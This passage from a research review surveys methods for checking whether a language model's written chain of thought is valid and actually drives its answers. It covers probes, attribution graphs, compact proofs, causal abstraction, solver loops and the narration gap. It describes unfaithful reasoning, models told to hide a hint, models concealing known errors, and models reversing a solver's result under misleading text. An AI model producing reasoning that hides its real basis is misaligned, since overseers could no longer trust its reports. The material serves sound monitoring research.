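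A correct or valid step may also have played no part in how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* and try to detect chains that misrepresent the model's process. To save computation, they trace attribution graphs from only a few informative tokens in each sentence. They then compare the resulting summary of the computation with a summary of the written reasoning, and treat a large difference as a warning. But the summary of the written reasoning is also made from the model's activations, so the method compares two summaries of the same computation and doesn't directly test whether the answer depended on the content of the sentences.

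### Predicting a wrong answer without being able to correct it

Other researchers train probes to predict whether a whole chain will end in a wrong answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Yuan, Su and colleagues trained such probes on 100 competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The model's own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong solutions and 4.87 for its correct ones.

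Results for other models varied more. The highest AUROC, 0.977 for a model with 72 billion parameters, comes from tests within the 100 training problems. For the smallest model, the AUROC was 0.918 in the equivalent tests and 0.724 on new problems.

A probe using activations from the first step alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier using the words of that step reached 0.59. The activations might only reflect how hard the problem is, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones got higher error scores on average, clearly in three models but barely in a fourth, and each comparison used at most 24 problems. Problem difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole signal. The researchers conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them, but a probe that can predict errors does not show that the model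 itself recognizes them.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

- **Steering.** They removed the error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered it by six points in the 3B model.
- **Selection.** They generated 12 solutions and chose the one with the lowest error score. For the 3B model, this was right 62% of the time, while taking the most common answer was right 75% of the time.
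- **Revision.** They asked the model to try again. When it always did so, accuracy fell by three points, and even retrying only the wrong answers gained just one.
- **Patching.** They mixed in activations from a correct solution to the same problem. With an equal mixture, the 3B model got every answer wrong.

They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The failed patching is weak evidence for this, because activations from another solution can disrupt the computation whether or not they carry a useful signal. In a further test, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which does not fit well with the statement that every intervention failed. However, the gain may be only two problems, since the reported rates are consistent with a test of just 15.

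The results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' two corrections. A multiplication feature affects a particular choice between operations. A probe for wrong answers combines signals from many different failures, so a single change may not correct them all.

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) had more success selecting among solutions. They compared the change each solution produced in the model's activations with the average changes for correct and incorrect solutions. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, this method recognized 89.5% of a 4B model's correct solutions, but only 51.3% of its incorrect ones.

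### Finding where a chain can no longer recover

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. When a chain of reasoning ended in a wrong answer, they had the model continue many times from various points in it. They count a chain as unrecoverable once continuing from the current step, or from any later one, has at most a 10% chance of giving a correct answer.

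Suppose the chance of success is 60% before the first step, and then 10%, 50%, 5% and 0% after steps one to four. The chain is lost at the third step. The earlier fall to 10% does not count, because the chance then rises to 50%. If V* is at most 0.1 from the start, the researchers classify the problem as beyond the model's ability. If V* stays above 0.1, they classify the chain as a near miss, and another attempt might succeed.

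A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only simple text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The probe also missed most of the serious failures. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of the chains that were lost partway as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the near misses. Another probe, trained differently on the same activations, tended to rank these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so a probe's score depends heavily on its training.

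The probes were no better at finding the step where a chain was lost. This step usually comes late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained for the task. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, they tested only a different probe, which did worse than the rule.

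The activations may still contain the location of the faulty step. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setting. For about half of the chains, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier step. The target steps are also uncertain, because the researchers estimated each chance of success from only 4 to 16 continuations.

Even a perfect detector of this point might not find the first invalid step. A model can make an invalid inference and correct it later, so the chain is still recoverable after that step. A valid step can also make the chain unrecoverable if it leads the model towards a method it can't complete. The researchers counted a continuation as successful whenever its final answer was right, so a chain can count as recoverable even if the model reaches the answer through an invalid argument.

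## Proving properties of the model's internal computation

Probes and attribution graphs can suggest that a step is wrong, but both are sometimes wrong themselves. Several research groups have tried to go further and prove what part of a network computes. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same while it runs. A statement about its outputs on a given set of inputs is therefore a mathematical statement that researchers can try to prove.

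### The claim to be proved

The claim concerns a declared set of inputs D, a circuit C and a stated rule P, which is a short program that people can read:

C(x) = P(x) for every x in D

In Charlie's case, D could contain the benefits question with every birth year from 1924 to 2023, and P could be "answer yes if 2023 minus the birth year is less than 21". The investigator also has to specify which outputs count (here, the scores for "yes" and "no") and what replaces the rest of the network when the circuit runs alone (for example, zeros). To connect the circuit to the whole model M, the investigator needs the further claim that C(x) = M(x) on the same inputs.

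Because there are only 100 birth years, running the circuit on every input proves the claim. This becomes impractical when several parts of the input vary at once.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how far understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs.

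Running a model on every possible input of four numbers takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations. With inputs of 20 numbers, it would take 2¹⁴⁸, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

The researchers worked out the models' method by studying the weights. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the head copies what it attends to into the output. Because the copied result is a weighted average over the four positions, a mixture of smaller numbers roughly can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would.

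For the input 30, 7, 50, 20, the researchers need to check only inputs made up of the largest number (50), the last number (20) and copies of one other number from the list. They treat the last number separately because the model computes its answer at the last position. This leaves at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000, and for each one they assume the least favorable order. Even shorter proofs examine parts of the model separately and consider only two numbers at a time.

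| Proof | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without a correction for shared numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The models are the same in every row. The proven accuracy falls because the researchers must count a model's answer as wrong whenever the argument doesn't prove it right.

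The correction in the third row addresses an avoidable error that comes from bounding parts of the model separately. Suppose two parts both depend on the largest number. We may combine the worst case for one part when that number is 10 with the worst case for the other when it is 60, which can't happen on a single input. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the largest number from one part to the other before they take the worst cases.

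The reduction in computation is larger for longer inputs. For lists of 20 numbers, the proof based on three numbers established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. A lower bound on accuracy is still weaker than the claim that the model follows the rule on every input. These models are also much simpler than a model that writes a chain of thought, since they output a single number and have no MLPs. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models, and that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can understand those models well enough.

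### When small errors might all line up

Much of the accuracy lost in the shorter proofs comes from parts of the model with no apparent structure. In these models, nearly all of the attention between numbers follows one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a short proof has to avoid multiplying them out. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, which left a small remainder for each, and they had to assume that the remainders combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

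Suppose 10,000 leftover terms can each move a score up or down by 0.001. The score moves by 10 if they all move it in the same direction, but typically by about 0.1 if their directions are independent. A proof has to allow for a change of 10 unless someone can show that the terms don't all move the score in the same direction.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks, because it is generally hard to prove that structure is absent. It proposes "heuristic explanations" instead, which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and give a best estimate on that basis. Similarly, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Such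 an estimate may change if someone later finds structure it left out. For the models that find the largest number, a heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

The center judges how good such an explanation is by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we have it, both measured in bits. Its example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 settings of its eight inputs.

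- With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.
- One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, and "something or its negation" is always true. Describing this pattern costs 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

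The last explanation is also a proof. The second isn't, but it still accounts for much of the behavior.

In 2025 the center adopted a narrower goal, which its post *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. For layers of width n and a small enough target error ε, this takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

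These networks have no attention, and extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem. A heuristic estimate can also be badly wrong if it misses some structure, such as a rare phrase that makes the model answer without using its written steps. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which sets out the center's plans, therefore calls for an estimator that holds up against adversaries.

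### Testing an interpretation piece by piece

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also offer evidence rather than proof. They state exact conditions that an interpretation of a network should meet, then use test data to estimate how often the interpretation fails them.

They trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and the model has to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. This one is satisfiable, for instance with x₀ true and the other two false. With ten clauses and up to five variables, the model was right 99.76% of the time. The researchers describe its method as a program with three parts:

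1. The first layer turns the text into a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula against various sets of the 32 possible assignments.
3. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

To compare the program with the network, they need a function α that translates activations into the program's symbols, such as clauses, and a function γ that translates symbols back into activations. They then require four things, which they call axioms, for each part i:

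- **Prefix equivalence.** The network's activations after part i, translated by α, match what the program has computed by that point.
- **Component equivalence.** The same match holds when part i of the program starts from the network's own translated activations.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Replacing the network's first i parts with the program's, and translating back with γ, leaves the final output unchanged.
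- **Component replaceability.** Replacing part i alone leaves the final output unchanged.

If tᵢ stands for the network's first i parts, hᵢ for the program's, and α₀ for the translation of the input, the first axiom is

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(α₀(x))] ≥ 1 − ε

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of ten parts is wrong on a different 10% of inputs, the whole program may be wrong on every input.

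The table gives the error rates ε, as upper limits of 95% confidence intervals from about 80,000 test formulas.

| Part | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Neurons | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Output | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The program predicts the final output well but mispredicts the state of the neurons for up to 18% of formulas. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under any assignment in a fixed set. It predicted the neurons less accurately, with an error rate of 30.9%, but replacing the first two parts of the network with it changed only 0.3% of outputs. Someone who compared only final outputs would therefore choose the description that fits the model's internal state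 less well.

The axioms could in principle apply to any network, but they require an interpretation to test. For this model, the researchers first had to find the algorithm by studying attention patterns in the first layer and training decision trees to describe the neurons in the second. Testing on random formulas also doesn't show whether the interpretation holds for unusual ones.

### Causal abstraction and parasite features

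The usual test of whether a network implements an algorithm is causal abstraction, which compares what happens when an investigator makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. For example, the ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. In the algorithm, replacing the first problem's carry with the second's changes the answer from 91 to 81. In the network, the investigator makes the same replacement in the part of the activations thought to hold the carry. This is a targeted form of activation patching.

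The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after every such swap. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps after which the outputs match, called interchange intervention accuracy. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers have extended such tests to large language models. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao used the measure on a two-layer transformer that adds 1 to binary numbers. They found an accuracy of at least 0.95 for each of three operations prescribed by theory, while incorrect specifications scored no better than chance.

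A variable such as the carry rarely occupies a single neuron, so researchers train a mathematical map to find it. If the map can take any form, the test is uninformative because, under reasonable assumptions, some map will match any network to any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves this and reports accuracies above 80% even for networks with random weights. Researchers therefore often allow only linear maps.

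*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one direction in a model's activations distinguishes sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and another controls whether the next word is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate, which the paper calls a parasite feature. Swapping that coordinate between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" also moves the activations along the verb direction, so the next word changes. The model then appears to choose the verb by the subject's gender, though it doesn't do so in ordinary use. Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature for gender and verbs in Pythia 1B, a small open model, and proved that linear maps can link two such directions if the inputs separate cleanly enough.

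The false rule in the gender example would fail the full test, which by its printed definition also covers swaps between two sentences about women. These swaps hardly change the activations, so the model should still write "is", but the rule predicts "are".

The carry is a more serious case, because adding with a carry is a plausible account of what the model does. Using a linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B that controlled the tens digit as a carry should. But the direction that separated problems with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a feature that a model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions were aligned. When they removed the two-dimensional space containing the supposed carry, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional spaces left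 it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that the model may have compensated for the loss, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that it doesn't use the coordinate.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions, in which the swap uses a direction that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this isn't necessarily a fault, because a genuine representation can overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues answer that both of their directions can be active in ordinary use, and that the fault lies in linking two things that are separate in the model. They define "separate" only informally, so there is no exact test for whether a feature is parasitic.

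The lookup experiment on written steps avoids this problem because it replaced all the activations at a position without training a map. An investigator who does train a map should also remove the feature from ordinary runs and check whether the model still gets the answer.

### A circuit altered so that a solver could check it

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to the claim in its exact form. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and its task is to close a quotation with a single or double mark that matches the opening one. The rule P copies the type of the opening mark, and D contains 1,280 prompts.

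Somani first prepared a model that would be easier to check:

- Somani trained it with attention and activation functions made of straight-line pieces, which solvers handle well.
- Further training removed all 25 normalization steps, which involve division and square roots. The model's prediction error on web text rose only slightly, from 3.197 to 3.206.

Somani then searched this model for a small circuit that followed the rule exactly. The last search produced a candidate with 17 connections, which gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. The 17-connection circuit's one error was enough to refute a claim about every input, so Somani altered the model again. Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and adjusted only those heads'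 weights.

The final circuit has three connections: from the input tokens to the first MLP, from there to one program head, and from the head to the scores for the two quotation marks. Somani proved four properties of it:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit follows the rule on all 1,280 prompts.
- **Invariance.** Changes to irrelevant parts of the prompt don't affect its choice.
- **Necessity.** Removing any of the three connections changes the choice on some prompts (640 for each).
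- **Robustness.** Changing every final activation by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

As Somani notes, running the prompts would be enough to compare the circuit's choices with the rule. Robustness needs a proof because it covers infinitely many possible changes. If the correct mark leads by a margin m, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights that turn activation i into the scores for the two marks, then changes of at most ε can reduce the lead by at most

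ε × (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

The choice is therefore safe whenever m exceeds this amount. Across all the prompts, the smallest change that could alter it was about 0.015.

The proof applies to the altered circuit on these prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the set. It also doesn't show that the full model relies on the program. With both program heads disabled, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the original network already had another way to reach the answer. In earlier attempts, Somani retrained all the weights, after which the model made the same choices without the programs. The circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, but the full model mostly doesn't need its program, just as a model may not need a step in its written reasoning.

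### What a proof about a chain of thought would need

Suppose we want to prove that a large model uses the written age in Charlie's chain. We could let D contain copies of the chain with every age from 0 to 100, and let P answer yes when the written age is under 21. If the model always picks the most likely next token and answers immediately, 101 runs are enough to check whether its answers follow P. But this repeats the text-editing test, and has the same risk that the model ignores a number because someone has altered it. To prove that the answer in the original run depended on the written age, we would also have to rule out other routes through the full model, and Somani's proof does not rule them out.

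Proving a claim about chains in general would mean covering far more inputs. The exhaustive proof for four numbers covered 1.7 × 10⁷ inputs, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Researchers would have to group the texts by what the model does with them, and nobody understands a large model well enough to do that. The rule P is also harder to write. "Output the largest number" needs no interpretation, but a rule for when an English argument supports its answer depends on a faithful translation of the argument.

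The model also writes its chain of reasoning over hundreds of rounds, and the exceptions add up, as they do with uncertain premises. Proving that each round follows the rule on at least 99.9% of inputs would guarantee only that all 400 rounds of a chain follow it on at least 60% of inputs.

Other formal work has similar limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous region around each input, but only for image networks. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts copies of a transformer's layers, along with certificates that a program can recheck. Each certificate covers how closely a copy matches the original on particular data, not on every input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and Hadad and colleagues' method for finding circuits with guarantees still work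 only on small models.

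## Joining a check of the argument to a check of the computation

A logical check and a test of the model's internals can both succeed, but on different steps of the reasoning. Suppose a model gives two arguments that Charlie qualifies for benefits, a valid one based on his age and household and an invalid one based on the fact that he was born on a Tuesday. A solver could accept the first argument while the model's answer depends on the second.

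The written steps are therefore jointly sufficient for an answer if a single set of steps meets two conditions:

- Together with acceptable and consistent premises, the steps in the set entail the answer, and each step follows from the premises and the steps before it.
- Every step in the set is load-bearing.

Barez and colleagues think written reasoning must follow the standards of correct reasoning, influence the answer, and disclose every relevant cause of the answer. Joint sufficiency doesn't include the last requirement. In the thyroid study, most of the influence of the patient's sex passed through reasoning that almost never gave sex as a reason. Such reasoning could be jointly sufficient and still leave out something the reader would want to know.

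### Four outcomes for Charlie

An argument can be valid or invalid, and the model can have used it or not.

| | The model used the steps | The model did not use the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | The model states Charlie's age, that he lives with his parent Bob, and the rule, and it relies on all three. An auditor may conclude that Charlie qualifies if the premises are true, and that the model reached its answer through this argument. | The text is the same, but the model copied its answer from the caseworker's note. Charlie still qualifies if the premises are true, but the argument does not explain the model's answer. |
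| **Invalid argument** | Nothing establishes that Bob is Charlie's parent, and the model relies on the age and household alone. The answer is unsupported, and the model may make the same mistake about a claimant who lives with a landlord. | The model writes that Charlie was born on a Tuesday and so qualifies, but it copied the note. The text is no evidence that Charlie qualifies, and it does not explain the answer. |

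Tests don't always place a chain in one of these cells, because the solver may stop without a result or the translation may fail. Showing that a chain belongs in the right-hand column is especially hard, because a model may have used a step even if its answer stays the same when that step is removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several routes to an answer will appear not to use its steps, even if it reasons through all of them.

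Barez and colleagues discuss a model that, when asked for the square root of 144, may both recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and calculate the root. If an investigator deletes the written line "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. They take this to show that the model did not rely on the line. But they also describe a "Hydra effect", in which another route takes over when one is blocked, so the model may have used the line before it was deleted. An auditor should record this result as "not shown to be used".

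### Using one derivation for both checks

A formal derivation can establish that an argument is valid. It also determines what the answer should become if one step changes, and a good patching experiment needs that prediction.

To avoid a yes-or-no answer, which a disrupted model could get by luck, suppose that the rule pays £10 a week for each year by which a child is younger than 21. The model writes that Charlie turns 18 in 2023, that he is three years short of 21, and that he therefore gets £30. A combined check would proceed as follows:

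1. Translate the premises and steps into formulas: age = 18, gap = 21 − age, benefit = 10 × gap. To test the translator, give it a deliberately broken version of each step as well.
2. Have a solver confirm that the premises are consistent, that each step follows from what it cites, and that the steps entail £30.
3. Change the age to 15 and have the solver derive the new answer. The gap becomes 6 and the benefit £60. The solver also confirms that no other amount is possible.
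4. Change Charlie's birth year in the question from 2005 to 2008, so that the model itself writes "15", and save the activations at that number.
5. Rerun the model on the original question, replace the activations at "18" with the saved ones, and let the model write the rest.
6. Compare its answer with £60.
7. Repeat this for every step the argument needs. As a control, put the same activations at unrelated positions.

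For the third instruction, the investigator has to remove the premises that imply the original age and keep the ones used to derive the benefit from the age. If the formulas still contain the birth year 2005, an age of 15 contradicts them, and the solver can then prove any answer.

If the model answers £60, it used the written age as the formulas describe. If it still answers £30, the test has not shown that it used the age. Any other amount is ambiguous, because the patch may have disrupted the computation or the model may have applied a different rule to the age.

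When an argument is invalid, the solver often can't supply a prediction, because the formulas don't determine the answer. The investigator can instead ask the model the altered question and use the model's answer as the prediction. This can show that the model used a bad argument, but only if its answer to the altered question is fairly stable from run to run.

### How close existing experiments come

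No published system appears to check a chain of thought with a solver and then patch the activations of the same steps. The lookup experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane comes closest, because a program confirmed the predicted answer for every changed fact. But the program checked only the problems, not the model's written reasoning. That check would be easy to add, since a program could compare each name the model writes with the list of facts.

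Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the structure of an argument with the model's behavior on more ordinary problems. A language model first picks out, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps that supports it. The researchers then measure how much the supporting steps help the model under study to predict the new step (D₂), and how much the rest of the chain adds to that (D₁). Their score is the share of the dependence that the argument does not account for:

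score = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

To test the score, they told a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that an expert considered its original answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The score for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. When they gave the model an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole chain rose by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points across three sets of problems.

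The method defines a step's support as earlier steps from which the step can be derived. This assumes that such steps exist, so the method does not test whether the argument is valid. It measures dependence on earlier steps, not on the prompt. If a model copied its answer from the caseworker's note, the score would reflect this only indirectly, through a weaker dependence on the supporting steps. Neither this score nor a related one for wasted reasoning had a consistent relationship with whether answers were correct.

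Two other studies combine related measurements. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) has GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each step follows from its premises, and separately uses probes to find the point after which a model consistently predicts the right answer. It uses no solver, and a probe can't show that the model used a step. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) uses probes to read from a model's activations whether it judges a solution valid, and finds that patching in activations from an invalid answer often reversed the model's verdict. These results concern how a model judges a solution, which may differ from how it reaches its own answers. The verdict can also be wrong, so the model's internal representation of "valid" can't replace a solver.

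### What ordinary language lacks

The lookup task is convenient because the name "Prin" appears in the formal derivation, the written step and a few adjacent tokens, so an investigator who wants to change that part of the argument knows which activations to replace.

The claim that Bob is Charlie's parent is harder to locate in the model. A single formula, Parent(bob, charlie), expresses it, but the model may represent it across several layers and several words, some of them in the question. Activations from a run in which Bob is a landlord may also carry information about rent or Charlie's independence. If patching in these activations changes the answer, the investigator can't be sure that changing "parent" to "landlord" was responsible.

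Joining the two checks requires a tested match between formulas and activations, which is still missing. The matched activations would have to change when the truth of Parent(bob, charlie) changes, stay the same when only the wording changes, and affect the answer as the formula predicts. The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues require such a translation, but they had to work it out by hand for a two-layer model. For large models, trained maps can also find features that the model doesn't ordinarily use, as with the supposed carry feature in addition problems.

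Without an exact derivation, there may also be no single predicted answer to compare with the model's. For example, if the register lists Charlie at Bob's address and the investigator changes the register, the reasonable answer depends on what else is in the record.

### What the error rates imply together

A hypothetical example shows how errors pass through both checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 written steps are invalid, and that the translator silently corrects 18 of them. Of the 900 valid steps, 18 fail because of translation errors and 882 pass. These rates are close to those of the linear algebra checker. Suppose also that 77% of steps are load-bearing, as in the lookup task, and that the patching test identifies them perfectly.

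| | Steps | Pass the logical check | Pass and are load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 900 | 882 | about 679 |
| Invalid | 100 | 18 | about 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | about 693 |

About 693 steps pass both tests, and 2% of them are invalid, the same share as among all the steps that passed the logical check. On these assumptions, the patching test identifies which steps the model used, but a step that passes both tests is no more likely to be valid than one that passes only the logical check.

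The 2% depends heavily on how often the model makes mistakes. If 500 of the 1,000 steps were invalid, the same translator would pass 90 invalid steps and 490 valid ones, so about 16% of the passing steps would be invalid.

The figure of 693 assumes that passing the logical check is independent of being load-bearing. Without that assumption, 770 load-bearing steps and 900 passing ones could overlap in as few as 670 steps or as many as 770. There are reasons to expect some dependence:

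- Models sometimes write a wrong number and calculate with the right one. Invalid steps would then be load-bearing less often, and the patching test would remove some of the errors that the translator had hidden.
- Short calculations are easy to translate, but a model can often redo them internally. The steps most likely to pass the logical check might then be the least likely to be load-bearing.

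A whole argument is also harder to certify than a single step. If each step independently has a 69.3% chance of passing both tests, every step passes in about 23% of four-step arguments and less than 3% of ten-step arguments. Most failures would come from the patching test, which misses some steps that the model did use.

### Letting a solver produce the answer

Developers can avoid much of this work by designing the system so that the answer must come from the formal reasoning. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that models reason mainly in their activations and that the written steps only partly report this reasoning. But Wang makes an exception for systems in which a solver or another program computes the answer from an explicit formal text, since the text is then part of how the system reaches its answer.

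*Sequent-Prover* takes a step in this direction by training three open models to write programs for Z3, read the results, repair mistakes and then answer. It collected another model's attempts and kept those that reached the right answer with a substantive program. It trained the three models first to imitate these attempts and then to prefer them to weaker ones. On 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

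In this system, the model writes the final answer itself, and nothing forces that answer to match what the solver, Z3, returned. The model can also give Z3 the wrong check to run. For example, it may check only that "Charlie qualifies" is consistent with the premises, when a proof requires showing that the negation contradicts them. After training, 35.3% of the smallest model's calls to Z3 ended in a contradiction, up from 12.3%. This suggests that it was attempting more proofs, though some puzzles need only an arrangement that fits the clues.

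The developers also tried to detect "decorative" programs, which run correctly but leave out most of the problem while the model answers by other means. They count a program as grounded if it contains at least a quarter of the problem's main words. Words in comments count, although the improvement remained when the developers removed the comments. Their strictest measure requires a correct answer, a grounded program and at least one contradiction. As printed, however, the definition allows an attempt to meet this standard without a proof of its answer, because the grounded program and the contradiction can come from different calls, and the premises may simply contradict each other.

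A stricter system would have ordinary software read the solver's result and print the answer. The answer would then follow from the formulas and depend on them by construction. Anyone could confirm this dependence without patching, by changing a formula and running the solver again.

The formulas may still not match the original text, and *Sequent-Prover* acknowledges that no automatic check can certify in general that they do. It is also unclear why the model wrote those formulas. Suppose the user never said that Bob is Charlie's parent, but the caseworker's note says that the claim was approved. The model could add Parent(bob, charlie) because it needs that formula to get a yes. The solver would then derive its answer from a formula that the model added because of the note.

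### The narration gap

In many systems, a language model turns the solver's result into the sentence that the user reads. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the process into formalizing the question, deciding it with a solver, and narrating the result. A solver can support its result with a certificate that another program can check, but the certificate does not cover the model's sentence. Huang and Deng call this the narration gap.

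One study tested five open models on small logical formulas whose results had been checked twice. Under neutral conditions, the models almost always reported the solver's result correctly. When misleading text accompanied the result, they often reported the opposite conclusion. In many of these cases, the model repeated the solver's result accurately and then contradicted it, so software that checked only the repeated result would have missed the error. Warning the models about untrusted text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

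A model can also depart from a formal result without any misleading text. In the problem about Olympic medals, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" despite having a Lean proof that relied on an added premise. Its answer was more sensible than the proof, but Lean had not checked that answer.

Huang and Deng recommend having software state the final conclusion instead of the model. If Z3 finds that "Charlie does not qualify" contradicts the premises, the software prints "Charlie qualifies". They prove that a program can catch every reversed conclusion only if it can compute the right conclusion from the solver's result. In that case, the program can print the conclusion itself.

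This works for yes-or-no questions, amounts and other answers that the solver's result determines. A person still has to check that the fixed sentence matches the formula, including details such as the year, but only once for each kind of question. The method works less well for a medical explanation that combines the result with advice and exceptions, because the result does not determine the whole text.

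### The case for looking inside the model

Barez and colleagues give an example of why it matters which computation produced an answer. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust the text would try to fix the system's detection, when the error is in its classification.

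They propose three kinds of test, which need increasing access to the model:

- An investigator removes or rewords steps and checks whether the answer changes.
- Researchers train a second model to distinguish reasoning that produced an answer from plausible reasoning that did not.
- An investigator replaces or removes the activations tied to each step.

To train the second model, researchers need examples where they already know which reasoning the first model used. Barez and colleagues suggest creating the negative examples by altering important steps or writing plausible alternatives, assuming that such text influences the answer less. The second model might then learn to recognize altered text instead of unused reasoning.

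Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, sets out a research agenda for a system that would explain a model's internal computation to experts such as doctors and correct it at their request. To test a chain of thought, the system would:

1. locate the parts of the network that write the reasoning and those that produce the answer;
2. disrupt or patch the parts that write the reasoning and see whether the answer changes;
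3. look for a route from the question to the answer that bypasses the reasoning;
4. look for cases in which an expert finds a serious error in the reasoning although the answer is correct.

The first two tasks may be difficult because the same parts of a network can help both write the reasoning and produce the answer. Finding a bypass also would not prove that the model used it in a particular run. Barez proposes testing the system on models trained to write plausible reasoning while using shortcuts, so that researchers know what the system should find.

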